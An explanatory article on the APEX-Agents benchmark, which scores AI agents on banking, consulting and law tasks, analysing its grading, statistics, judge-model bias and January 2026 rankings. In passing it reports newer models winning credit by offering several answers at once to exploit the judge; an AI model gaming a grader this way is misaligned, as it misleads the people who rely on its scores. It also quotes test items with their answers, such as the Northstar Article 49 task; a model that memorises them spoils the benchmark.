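# How frontier models scored and failed on Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark

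## What APEX-Agents asks of an agent and how it is graded

APEX-Agents is a benchmark that compares AI models on a fixed set of tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The AI training company Mercor published it in January 2026 with results for eight models. The best of them, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0% of the tasks on a single attempt. In late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the live leaderboard, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, with 84.2%, but on a smaller, revised set of tasks, so a score is hard to interpret without its date and the benchmark version.

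APEX-Agents tests agents, which here means language models that run in a loop, using software tools, until they give a final answer.

### Mercor and its business

Mercor, a San Francisco company that three school friends started in 2023, pays professionals to produce material that AI companies use to train and test their models. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), said the company had more than five million experts in its network and announced a funding round that valued Mercor at $20 billion. Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, passed $2 billion in June 2026.

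Brendan Foody explained what the money buys in a talk that the venture capital firm published as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Most customers buy custom tasks, at anything from $50 to $10,000 each, and some large labs might take 50,000 a month. Others buy ready-made datasets, and a few hire experts by the hour. The tasks usually come inside a simulated workplace where a model can attempt them over and over, while training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. APEX-Agents has exactly this build, and Foody used it as his example. Mercor trained an open model, GLM 4.7, on 1,800 tasks of the APEX-Agents type with about $500,000 of computing, and its corporate law score rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. (Mercor does not allow anyone to train on the 480 public tasks: the dataset's page, Mercor's *APEX–Agents*, limits them to evaluation.)

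Mercor therefore sells the remedy for a low score on its own test, and it earns most of its revenue from the companies whose models it ranks. A financial document attributed about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 to AI model companies, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the main customers, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which recounts a report by The Information. Those three companies made six of the eight models in the January ranking. The best answer to this conflict of interest is that Mercor published the prompts, files, grading criteria, reference answers and the software that runs the agents, so anyone with the budget can repeat the test.

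### Thirty-three projects, acted out

Before anyone wrote a task, teams of professionals role-played whole projects. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, calls the result of each project a world, meaning a simulated workspace with its own files, mail, chat and applications. Experts began with a scenario modeled on work from their own careers. In one, consultants from the fictional NorthPoint Strategy Partners plan a five-year market expansion for a company called PureLife Wellness. Each team then took roles such as partner, associate and analyst, with one person as the customer, and spent five to ten days on the project. They sent emails, did research, decided what to deliver and built the spreadsheets, reports and slide decks from scratch.

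They did this in Google Workspace, according to *Introducing APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and Nitski, 2026). The file-storage company Box advised on how real firms arrange their folders, and Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, commented on the law worlds. The aim was realistic clutter, since a task at work may depend on a fact in a chat thread or the third tab of a spreadsheet. Foody said in his talk that models do a lot of the work of filling a legal world, using an outline in which lawyers specify the messages, files and file sizes.

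| Profession | Worlds | Files per world | Tasks | Criteria per task | Experts' time estimate | Tasks that require a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment banking | 10 | 172 | 160 | 2.93 | 1.36 hours | 27 |
| Management consulting | 11 | 165 | 160 | 4.68 | 1.69 hours | 11 |
| Corporate law | 12 | 161 | 160 | 4.57 | 2.40 hours | 20 |
| All | 33 | 166 | 480 | 4.06 | 1.82 hours | 58 |

Twenty-two of the worlds contain only invented organizations. Nine put real companies into fictional situations, and two mix real and invented ones. Every world has nine applications: calendar, chat, code execution, documents, a file system, mail, PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations. Together they offer 63 tools, each a single operation such as reading a spreadsheet tab or searching a PDF. Two of the banking worlds also include US company filings and market data on shares and bonds, which add 187 tools.

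None of the worlds has web search. Vidgen and colleagues switched it off so that agents tested next year would have the same information as agents tested today, and they put every file that a task needs into its world. This makes the tasks less realistic, because agents can do research only in the files provided. In an earlier Mercor survey of 227 professionals, research took up about a quarter of the lawyers' core work, more than any other activity.

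The tasks imitate only the core activities of these jobs, which are modeling, drafting and analysis. In the same survey, those activities took up 47% of working time across the three professions. Meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time made up the rest.

### How the tasks came about

Once a world was complete, experts wrote 8 to 20 tasks for it. The 256 experts who contributed to the benchmark had an average of 12.9 years of experience. Each task has a prompt, a rubric and a "gold output", which is a correct answer produced by an expert. The rubric lists one to ten grading criteria, each a short statement about the output that is either true or false. Experts were supposed to include only criteria essential to the task, so no marks are given for style or effort.

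The agent answers with a message in 422 of the 480 tasks. In 39 of the other 58, it has to create a spreadsheet, document or presentation, and in the remaining 19 it has to edit an existing one. In a typical message task, from the legal world that Foody showed in his talk, the agent has to use the case files to work out one oil company's maximum total liability compared with another's under a petroleum statute.

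While drafting a task, experts could run GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on it and use the outputs to make it harder. This matters for the scores because the resulting tasks are likely to be especially hard for those three models. APEX-Agents then tested all three, along with models that were not used in drafting, such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2.

### One run, from prompt to final answer

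Vidgen and colleagues print one task, chosen for its brevity. The user wants the price-to-earnings ratio of the consumer health company Kenvue (ticker KVUE) to two decimal places. This ratio is the share price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. For the price, the agent must use the implied share price from the project's discounted cash flow (DCF) model, a spreadsheet that values a company by its expected future cash. For the profit, it must use diluted earnings per share, which count the shares that options and similar rights could still create, from the annual financials dated December 23, 2025.

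The division is easy, and the difficulty is in finding the right two numbers. To use invented figures, if the model implied a price of $21.00 and diluted earnings were $0.75 a share, the answer would be 28.00. An agent that used basic earnings of $0.76 from the neighboring line would answer 27.63 and fail. It would also fail if it used the share's market price or an older set of accounts.

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task. It takes place inside a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools and runs it in a loop. Mercor's harness is part of an open-source package called Archipelago. Every agent gets the same system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the task. These instructions require the agent to attempt the task independently, without asking for help or clarification, to use code for calculations, and to keep exact values unless told to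 round.

The rule against asking questions makes the tasks different from office work, where a junior banker who finds two versions of a model in a folder would ask the associate which one is current. The agent has to find the answer in the files or guess.

The loop follows a pattern called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. At each step the agent takes in the current state, reasons about what to do next, calls one or more tools and gets the results. It starts with only a to-do list and a few tools for finding other tools, then adds what it needs to a "toolbelt", because descriptions of all 63 tools would take up much of the text that the model can hold at once. For the KVUE task, the agent might add the file and spreadsheet tools, list the folders, open the valuation model, find the implied price, open the accounts, read off the earnings and divide in code. Adding tools takes extra steps.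 Agents did it about 200,000 times in January, or six or seven times per run.

Long runs produce more text than fits in a model's context window. When a run has filled 70% of the window, the harness replaces the older material with a summary and keeps the last ten messages unchanged. This lowers the risk that an agent fails because it runs out of context, though the summary can presumably also omit a figure the agent needs later.

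An agent normally ends a run by calling a final-answer tool to submit its answer with a status. If it has not finished after 250 steps, the harness stops the run, and the timeout counts as a failure. Vidgen and colleagues chose this limit after inspecting runs and finding that agents still going at that point were typically stuck in a loop.

### The verdict

Another language model, the judge model, then grades the output. For the January results, this was Gemini 3 Flash on a low reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Flash was also the top-ranked model, so the grading may have been biased in its favor. Archipelago compares snapshots of the world from before and after the run to identify what the agent changed. A helper model selects the output to grade, such as the agent's message or an edited spreadsheet. The judge model grades each criterion separately, using the task prompt, the output and the log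 of changes, and returns "Met" or "Not met" with a short explanation.

The judge model receives the agent's output but not the steps that led to it. An agent that reaches the right KVUE ratio by a lucky mistake therefore passes. If it finds both inputs but rounds the result wrongly, it fails a criterion that requires the exact figure. A client would probably judge the same way, since they would also have only the finished work, but the grades alone cannot show why a run failed.

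Each of the eight agents attempted each of the 480 tasks eight times. That makes 30,720 runs and about 125,000 separate verdicts.

### Pass@1, Pass@8, Pass^8 and mean score

Eight runs per task allow several different scores. Write $c_t$ for the number of runs, out of eight, in which an agent meets every criterion of task $t$, and $s_{t,r}$ for the share of that task's criteria that it meets in run $r$. Then:

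$$\text{Pass@1} = \frac{1}{480}\sum_{t} \frac{c_t}{8} \qquad\qquad \text{Pass@8} = \frac{1}{480}\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[c_t \geq 1]$$

$$\text{Pass\textasciicircum 8} = \frac{1}{480}\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[c_t = 8] \qquad\qquad \text{Mean score} = \frac{1}{480}\sum_{t} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{r=1}^{8} s_{t,r}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

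Pass@1, the main score in January, is the chance that one run on a randomly chosen task meets every criterion. It is averaged over all eight runs of each task to give a steadier estimate than a single run would. Pass@8 is the share of tasks the agent completes at least once in eight runs, a rough ceiling on what it can do. Pass^8 is the share it completes in all eight runs, which is more relevant to someone who plans to use the work without checking it. The mean score gives credit for partly correct work.

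Four invented tasks show how far the numbers can drift apart for one and the same agent:

| Invented task | Criteria | What happens in eight runs | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | All eight pass | 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 4 | Four pass, four meet 3 of 4 criteria | 50% | 1 | 0 | 87.5% |
| C | 4 | All eight meet 2 of 4 criteria | 0% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
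| D | 2 | All eight meet none | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| **Average** | | | **37.5%** | **50%** | **25%** | **59.4%** |

Someone could cite 59% to promote this agent or 25% to criticize it. Mercor has also varied its headline metric. The January paper ranks agents by Pass@1, while Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, a later web page about the same 480 tasks, calls the mean score the primary metric for its leaderboard.

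The scores also have sampling error, since another 480 similar tasks would have given slightly different results. To estimate it, Vidgen and colleagues draw 10,000 random samples of 480 tasks from their own set, allowing repeats within each sample, and recompute the score for each. Gemini 3 Flash's score of 24.0% has a 95% interval of 20.7% to 27.3%.

### What all-or-nothing grading does to a score

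Pass@1 gives no credit to an attempt that misses even one criterion, so the pass rate can fall quickly as the number of criteria grows. An agent that meets each criterion 80% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 64% of tasks with two criteria, 41% with four ($0.8^4 = 0.41$), and 11% with ten.

Mercor's defense is that every criterion is a must-have. A memo that gets the liability figure right but names the wrong company as liable is useless, whatever else it gets right. That is reasonable, but the number of criteria also depends on how finely an expert chose to divide the answer, so the same memo could face two criteria or six. Some banking tasks require a long chain of calculations to reach a single number, and the rubric may check only that number. A lower pass rate on tasks with longer rubrics therefore does not by itself mean that the work was harder.

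The 41% is also more pessimistic than actual results, because criteria are not independent. An agent that opens the wrong contract tends to fail all of them, while opening the right one may well lead it to meet them all. In the January results, Gemini 3 Flash had a mean score of 39.5%. Of the 480 tasks, 92 have one criterion, 79 have two and 309 have at least three. If the model had met every criterion independently at a flat rate of 39.5%, its Pass@1 could not have been above about 14%, but it was 24.0%. The criteria it met were concentrated in certain tasks, partly because some tasks are easier than others.

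### Checking the judge model

The scores depend on a language model's grades, so Vidgen and colleagues compared those grades with people's. They took 60 tasks, 20 from each profession, with 249 criteria in total, and collected outputs from three of the models. Experts who could not see the judge model's grades labeled each output against its task's criteria, producing 747 labels.

The judge model agreed with 736 of them, an accuracy of 98.5%. It passed 7 of the criteria that the experts had failed (1.3%) and failed 4 of those they had passed (1.9%). Vidgen and colleagues advise caution when comparing models whose scores differ by less than one percentage point.

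Because an answer must meet every criterion to pass a task, the judge model's two types of error affect task scores differently. If the errors are independent, a flawless answer to a four-criterion task has about a 7% chance of being wrongly failed on at least one criterion, and so failing the task. An answer that misses one criterion wrongly passes only about 1.3% of the time. This would slightly lower the scores of good agents. The estimate is rough because it is based on only four wrong fails and seven wrong passes. The judge model also made no mistakes on the 480 gold outputs, though those are probably easier to grade, since experts had matched each one to its rubric by hand.

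Despite high agreement in January, the judge model later gave credit to newer models that offered several answers at once, because it checked whether the right content was present. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced it in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*.

### Checking the tasks

The tasks themselves could be flawed, with a missing file or a rubric that marks down a correct answer. Mercor checked for this with a baselining study, in which experts completed 96 tasks, a fifth of the benchmark, from scratch. No expert had written or reviewed the task they were given. They found minor problems with the prompt, the rubric or the accompanying data in 10% of the tasks.

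Vidgen and colleagues fixed these problems and applied the fixes to the remaining tasks. If the 384 tasks outside the sample had such problems at the same rate, they held nearly 40 before the fixes, and it is hard to say how many of those were caught. When Bennett and colleagues revised the test in September 2026, they still found places where tasks could have been more specific, and they kept 240 tasks after three rounds of expert audits.

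Experts in the study took an average of 1.37 hours on each of the 96 tasks. Vidgen and colleagues conclude that the task writers had overestimated the time by 0.45 hours, or 33%, but they compare the experts' average with the writers' estimate for the whole benchmark, 1.82 hours. The writers' estimate for the same 96 tasks was 1.70 hours, so they overestimated by 0.33 hours, or 24%. If they overestimated by the same proportion across the benchmark, an average APEX-Agents task takes a professional a little under an hour and a half.

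The paper gives no pass rate for these experts, which would be the most useful comparison for the 24.0%. There is no reason to assume it would be near 100%. Later in the year, Mercor measured people on a different benchmark. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) had 12 junior accountants do simplified versions of that benchmark's accounting tasks, and they scored about 37% on average.

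## How the eight models ranked in January 2026

Vidgen and colleagues tested eight models from five companies, with reasoning set to high wherever the maker offers a choice. Two of the models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2 Thinking, have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The other six are closed and available only through a company's service.

| Model | Maker | Weights | Pass@1 | 95% interval | Mean score |
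|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google DeepMind | Closed | 24.0% | 20.7–27.3% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Closed | 23.0% | 19.8–26.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 18.4% | 15.5–21.3% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | Closed | 18.4% | 15.7–21.1% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | 18.3% | 15.4–21.3% | 32.9% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Closed | 15.2% | 12.8–17.7% | 30.3% |
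| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | Open | 4.7% | 3.3–6.1% | 14.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Open | 4.0% | 2.9–5.2% | 11.5% |

The models rank in the same order by Pass@1 and by mean score. With one attempt at each of the 480 tasks, Gemini 3 Flash would complete about 115, GPT-5.2 about 110, each of the next three models about 88, and Kimi K2 Thinking 19. The top two are so close that a slightly different set of tasks could easily have reversed them.

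### Eight ranks or three groups

The 95% intervals are an imprecise way to compare two models, because a harder set of tasks would have lowered both scores. Since all eight models did the same tasks, it is better to compare them task by task, as Vidgen and colleagues did with McNemar's exact test.

The test uses only the tasks that one model passes and the other fails, because the rest do not favor either model. Suppose that, out of 480 tasks, models A and B both pass 70 and both fail 330. A alone passes 50, and B alone passes 30. If the models were equally good, each of those last 80 tasks would be as likely to go to A as to B, and a split at least as lopsided as 50 to 30 would happen by chance about 3% of the time. That figure is the p-value, and researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 5%. With a split of 42 to 38, the p-value would be about 74%, and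 the result would not show which model is better.

Eight models make 28 pairs, which creates a second problem. If all the models were equally good, a 5% threshold would still produce one or two "significant" differences on average. Vidgen and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to no more than 5% of the differences declared significant, on average. It sorts the 28 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with its own threshold:

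$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{28} \times 0.05$$

The largest p-value that is at or below its threshold counts as significant, as does every smaller one. The 20th p-value, for Claude Opus 4.5 against GPT-5.2, is 0.0073, well below its threshold of 0.0357. The 21st, for Claude Opus 4.5 against Grok 4, is 0.0503, above its threshold of 0.0375, and the seven after it are also above theirs.

The 20 significant differences support dividing the eight models into three groups. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 lead, and each beat all six of the remaining models. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are in the middle, and each beat the two open models at the bottom. No two models within a group differ significantly.

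The paired test finds significant differences between some models whose intervals overlap. For example, GPT-5.2 is significantly better than Claude Opus 4.5, although the interval for GPT-5.2 starts at 19.8% and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 ends at 21.3%.

The correction doesn't change the results, because the same 20 pairs have p-values below 5% without it. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, sets a single threshold of 0.0018. GPT-5.2 would then no longer be significantly better than Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, while Gemini 3 Flash would keep all its significant wins. GPT-5.2's place among the leaders is therefore less secure than Gemini 3 Flash's.

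Two models may also differ in ability even when the gap between their scores is not statistically significant. To detect a true gap of one percentage point with one run per task, Mercor would need about 7,700 tasks, assuming that one model passes and the other fails on a fifth of them.

### From eight runs to one verdict

McNemar's test requires a single pass or fail for each model on each task. Vidgen and colleagues do not say how they reduced eight runs to one result, though their p-values rule out some methods.

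The paper's significance tests most likely used one run per task or some kind of majority rule across the eight runs. The reported results rule out three other methods. Counting a task as passed if at least one run succeeded would put Gemini 3 Pro slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, but the test has Flash clearly ahead ($p = 0.0003$). Requiring all eight runs to succeed would leave Flash with about 64 passed tasks, too few to produce the reported p-value of about $6 \times 10^{-23}$ for Flash against Kimi K2 Thinking. Treating all 3,840 runs per model as separate tasks would have made the p-value for GPT-5.2 against Claude Opus 4.5 far smaller than the reported 0.0073.

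This matters most in the middle group. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 differ by 0.1 points in Pass@1, or about half a task, which should give a p-value close to 1. The reported value is 0.35, so the tested results must have differed by more than the eight-run averages do. If Vidgen and colleagues used one run per task, choosing a different run would have shifted all the p-values a little, and the p-value for Claude Opus 4.5 against Grok 4 is very close to 5%. A test that used all eight runs might put Grok 4 in a group of its own.

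The ranking also comes from a single harness. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) ran two later models on the same 480 tasks with different sets of tools, and both scored higher with a Unix shell, a command line for working with files, than without one. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 with every set of tools, but a different harness could more easily change the order of the three January models that finished within 0.1 points of one another.

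### The winner as judge

Gemini 3 Flash also graded the answers, including its own. A language model may grade text like its own more generously, a bias known as self-preference. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge the risk and give three reasons to think it is small.

One safeguard against self-preference is that the judge model never sees the run, but this is partial at best, because Flash also wrote the output that it does see. The argument about the criteria is stronger. Self-preference can be lower when a judge checks a well-defined fact than when it rates something vague like helpfulness, and a criterion such as whether a memo gives the right liability figure leaves little room for subjective judgment.

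The last reason comes from Vidgen and colleagues' comparison of the judge model's grades with experts' grades. It covered 747 criteria, 84 of them for answers by Gemini 3 Flash, and the judge wrongly passed one of those 84. Vidgen and colleagues report this as a false positive rate of 1.2%, in line with the other agents. Their overall rate of 1.3% is not quite comparable, because it divides the errors only by the criteria that the experts had failed, while the rate for Flash divides by all 84. Dividing by all criteria gives 1.2% for Flash and 0.9% (6 of 663) for the other models.

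One false pass in 84 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 6.5%, so neither that difference nor the similarity supports any conclusion.

A bias of that size would matter mainly in close comparisons. A false pass changes a task's result mainly when the answer is exactly one criterion short. If a quarter of Flash's runs were one criterion short, an extra false-pass rate of 4% would add one point to its Pass@1. That is its whole lead over GPT-5.2, and the sample can't rule out a rate that high. Explaining its 5.6-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro would take a rate of about 22%. Even if half of Flash's runs were one criterion short, the rate would have to be about 11%, which the sample does rule out.

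So false passes could have decided which model came first, but they can hardly have put Flash in the leading group by themselves. Favoritism could also mean fewer wrongful fails, which Vidgen and colleagues do not report separately for Flash.

The obvious check is to use a judge model from another company. The testing firm Artificial Analysis built its own version of the benchmark, with 452 of the 480 tasks and its own harness. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it still used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, so its results cannot settle the question.

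The judge model that Bennett and colleagues introduced in September 2026 comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, not from Google. Models from Google's Gemini 4 family have since taken first place in all three professions on the revised test, according to Mercor's leaderboard page. Google's models can evidently win without a Google judge, but these are different models on partly rewritten tasks, so their results are weak evidence of which model deserved the extra point in January.

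### Tasks written against three of the models

The way the tasks were drafted may also have distorted the ranking. Experts could try tasks on a pool of three models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) and then make them harder. Foody and colleagues say this let them find cases where current models do not perform reliably. This is sensible for a benchmark meant to leave room for improvement, but it can be unfair to the three models in the pool.

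In an invented example, two equally good models, A and B, each pass 30 of 100 draft tasks. Both pass the same 20, and each passes 10 that the other fails. The writers test their drafts only on A and throw out the 30 that it passes. Of the 70 tasks left, A passes none and B passes 10, or 14%. B now looks much better than A only because the writers used A to test their drafts.

The real effect must have been far milder. Writers could keep a task even if no model failed it, and they could choose which of the three models to run. A change that makes a task harder for one model also usually makes it harder for the others. Still, the January results fit the pattern. The two leaders were not in the pool, and the three models that were, each from a different company, scored 18.4%, 18.4% and 18.3%. It is reasonable to infer that the drafting process lowered those three scores, though Vidgen and colleagues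 do not say so and did not test it.

The other three models, Grok 4, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2 Thinking, were also outside the pool, but all three scored lower than the models inside it. Being outside the pool was therefore not enough to earn a high score. It may still have helped, because these three may be weaker models that would have scored even lower if writers had drafted against them.

It is more useful to compare models of similar general ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score, and its model page *Gemini 3 Flash* lists GPT-5.2 at 157, Gemini 3 Pro at 153, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 at 152 each. GPT-5.2 was the strongest of the four by this measure, so its high place on APEX-Agents is unsurprising. But Gemini 3 Flash scored 5.6 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on APEX-Agents, even though their general scores were equal.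 That gap could come from a penalty for the models in the pool, or from Gemini 3 Flash being particularly good at working with tools and files.

The release dates make it harder to tell these apart. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, 2025 and Gemini 3 Flash on December 17, five weeks before Mercor published the benchmark. The two models outside the pool that did best were therefore also the two newest. The results by profession also include a counterexample, since GPT-5, which was in the pool, tied with GPT-5.2 for first place in investment banking.

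To measure the effect, someone would need to know which model each writer used on each task, and then check whether that model did unusually badly on it. The task metadata that Vidgen and colleagues describe covers output type, workflow and expected time, but not which model the writer used. The drafting process probably lowered the three models' scores, but nobody outside Mercor can say by how much. If it lowered them by as much as four or five points, the middle group and the leaders would be about equally good.

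### Why Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro

Google sells Flash as the smaller, faster and cheaper model and Pro as the stronger one, so it is odd to see Flash ahead by 5.6 points. The difference is unlikely to be luck, given the p-value of 0.0003. Both distortions could have contributed to it, since writers could draft against Pro but not Flash, and Flash graded the answers. (The grading may matter less here than elsewhere. If the judge model favors text in the style of its own family, Pro would have benefited too.)

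Flash also beat Pro on tests that Mercor was not involved in. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, reported in *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* (2025) that Flash outperformed Pro at coding as an agent, scoring 78% on SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark asks models to fix real bugs and grades the results with software tests rather than a judge model. According to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 3 Flash with Pro-level performance, rolling out now* (2025), Flash also did better on Toolathlon and MCP Atlas, which measure how well models use tools. These are Google's own launch results, but they suggest that at least part of the gap on APEX-Agents reflects a real difference in how well the two models work as agents.

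One explanation is that Flash had better training because it came out a month later. TBPN Digest's *Google's Logan Kilpatrick on Gemini 3 Flash* (2025), an interview summary, attributes Flash's wins to about a month of improvements in post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text. Those improvements were not ready when Pro shipped. *TAI #184*, from the newsletter Towards AI, similarly mentions hints from the Gemini team that Flash got advances in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) that missed the cutoff for Pro. Both accounts are secondhand. They are plausible, since companies use reinforcement learning to train models for long tasks with tools, but neither is about APEX-Agents.

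Flash may also have won by working longer. It averaged 54 steps per run to Pro's 24 and used about eight times as many tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. An agent that opens more files has a better chance of finding the right one. But Vidgen and colleagues did not vary how long the models could work, so they cannot show whether the extra steps caused the extra passes. One could test this by limiting Flash to 24 steps, or by having Pro check its work before answering, to see whether the gap closes. Kilpatrick puts Flash's price at less than a quarter of Pro's, but with eight times the tokens, a Flash run may well have cost more.

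Pro fell behind Flash in reliability, though it could do about as much of the work. Given eight attempts at each task, Pro completed 37.3% of the tasks at least once, and Flash completed 36.7%. The drafting process could have caused the gap in reliability, because writers would have been most likely to notice the tasks that Pro passed every time and make them harder. However, Grok 4 was just as inconsistent, and it was never in the pool.

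## How scores differed across banking, law and consulting

Each profession supplied 160 of the 480 tasks, and the January scores varied a good deal between professions. All figures below are Pass@1.

| Model | Investment banking | Corporate law | Management consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.7% | 25.9% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.3% | 18.9% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.6% | 20.2% | 13.2% |
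| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.8% | 23.9% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.3% | 15.3% | 12.3% |
| Grok 4 | 17.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.2% | 8.0% | 2.9% |
| **Average of the six closed models** | **23.1%** | **20.1%** | **15.3%** |

No model led in all three fields. GPT-5 tied for first in banking but had the lowest law score of the closed models. Five of the six closed models had their lowest scores in consulting, while GPT-5.2 had its lowest in law.

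Some of these differences could be due to chance. Vidgen and colleagues give confidence intervals only for the overall scores. Each profession has a third of the tasks, so its intervals would be about 1.7 times as wide. Gemini 3 Flash's overall margin of 3.3 points either way would grow to nearly 6 points within one profession, far more than its 2-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro in law.

Luck in the choice of tasks could produce a gap of about 7 points between two professions' averages, by a cautious estimate from the six overall intervals. The 7.8-point gap between banking and consulting is slightly larger than that, but the 4.8-point gap between law and consulting is not. The margin of error is probably wider than 7 points, because each profession's tasks come from only 10 to 12 worlds, and one confusing world can affect up to 20 tasks.

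### A single number at the end of a long calculation

Most of the 160 banking tasks are about what a company is worth. Sensitivity analysis, which recalculates a result under different assumptions, accounts for 46, and discounted cash flow valuations account for 42. Another 16 value a company by comparing it with similar ones, and 28 are valuations of other kinds. The remaining 28 cover leveraged buyouts (purchases made mostly with borrowed money), mergers, debt and market research.

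Banking rubrics are short because many of the prompts ask for just one value. Vidgen and colleagues give the example of an updated EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). The agent may have to update many other values first.

An invented valuation shows how easily this can go wrong. A company has sales of $1,000 million, and the project's model assumes that they will grow by 10% next year. The prompt asks for the implied share price if they grow by 8% instead. Next year's sales are then $1,080 million. If a tenth of that is left as free cash, the cash flow is $108 million. With a discount rate of 9% and growth of 3% a year after that, a standard formula gives the value of the whole company in millions of dollars:

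$$\text{Company value} = \frac{\text{next year's cash flow}}{\text{discount rate} - \text{later growth}} = \frac{108}{0.09 - 0.03} = 1{,}800$$

Subtracting net debt of $300 million leaves $1,500 million for the shareholders. With 50 million shares, that is $30.00 each. Any of three ordinary mistakes would change the answer:

| What the agent does | Company value | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correctly | $1,800 million | $30.00 |
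| Leaves sales growth at 10% | $1,833 million | $30.67 |
| Takes net debt of $320 million from last year's accounts | $1,800 million | $29.60 |
| Takes a 9.5% discount rate from an old version of the model | $1,662 million | $27.23 |

All three wrong prices fail, though the one calculated with the outdated debt is only about 1% off. If the rubric checks only the price, the agent gets no partial credit for correct steps, so its mean score for the task is also zero.

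A longer rubric does not necessarily make such a task much harder. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* describes a task in which the agent edits an existing merger model for two companies, BBDC and TVPG. The agent has to raise the assumed operating gains from combining the companies by 4.8 percentage points and lower the assumed fall in the buyer's share price by 2.1 percentage points.

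The agent then fills in two tables showing how the deal would affect each company's shareholders. Each table has four cells, one for each combination of bid premium (10% or 20%) and cash proportion (10% or 15%). The rubric has one criterion per cell, and for one cell the only acceptable value is 36.83%.

The eight exact values all come from the same financial model, so most of the difficulty is in setting it up. An agent that does this correctly would probably get all eight right, while one that enters 480 basis points as 0.48% instead of 4.8% would probably get all eight wrong.

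In banking, Gemini 3 Flash finished about one task behind the joint leaders, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The open models completed very few of the 160 tasks. GPT-OSS-120B scored 2.7%, or about four tasks, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 1.2%, or about two.

The behavior of a third open model, GLM-4.7, suggests a reason. It used code in only 19% of the runs examined in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026). It often failed to open the right documents, and in many cases it answered that it could not find the files. An agent like that can still write something sensible about a contract, but it has little chance of recalculating a valuation. It is unclear whether the two open models in the January ranking behaved the same way.

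### Northstar's log files and Article 49

Legal research is the largest category in law, with 47 tasks, followed by contract review (30), risk assessment (24), due diligence on companies before deals (18) and compliance program review (16). The other 25 tasks include litigation strategy, drafting court motions and internal investigations.

A TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana quotes part of the prompt for a law task about Northstar, a company whose production systems in the European Union had an outage. In the first 48 minutes of the outage, Northstar's engineers sent one or two bundles of event logs containing personal data to an analytics vendor in the United States. The agent has to say whether Northstar, under its own policies, can reasonably treat these exports as consistent with Article 49, and the correct answer is yes.

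Article 49 is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU. For a transfer to be lawful, ordinarily either the European Commission must have decided that the destination protects data adequately, or the exporter must put safeguards in place, such as a contract with standard clauses that the Commission has approved.

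Article 49 provides exceptions for specific situations where neither of these applies. For example, a company may send someone's data abroad with that person's explicit consent, or when the transfer is necessary for a contract with them, for a legal claim or to save a life. As a last resort, it may rely on its own "compelling legitimate interests", but only if the transfer is not repetitive, involves a limited number of people and serves an interest that their rights do not outweigh. It must also assess the circumstances, provide suitable safeguards, and inform the data protection authority and the people concerned.

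A careful agent would first check whether an ordinary route already covers the vendor, because then Northstar would not need Article 49. It would then look for an exception that fits an outage. The phrase "one or two" matters because routine daily exports would count as repetitive.

The prompt also makes Northstar's policies part of the standard, so the agent has to find and read them. A hypothetical policy might let engineers send logs abroad during the first hour of an outage if they need outside help to restore service, as long as they record the export afterward. Two exports within 48 minutes would fit such a policy.

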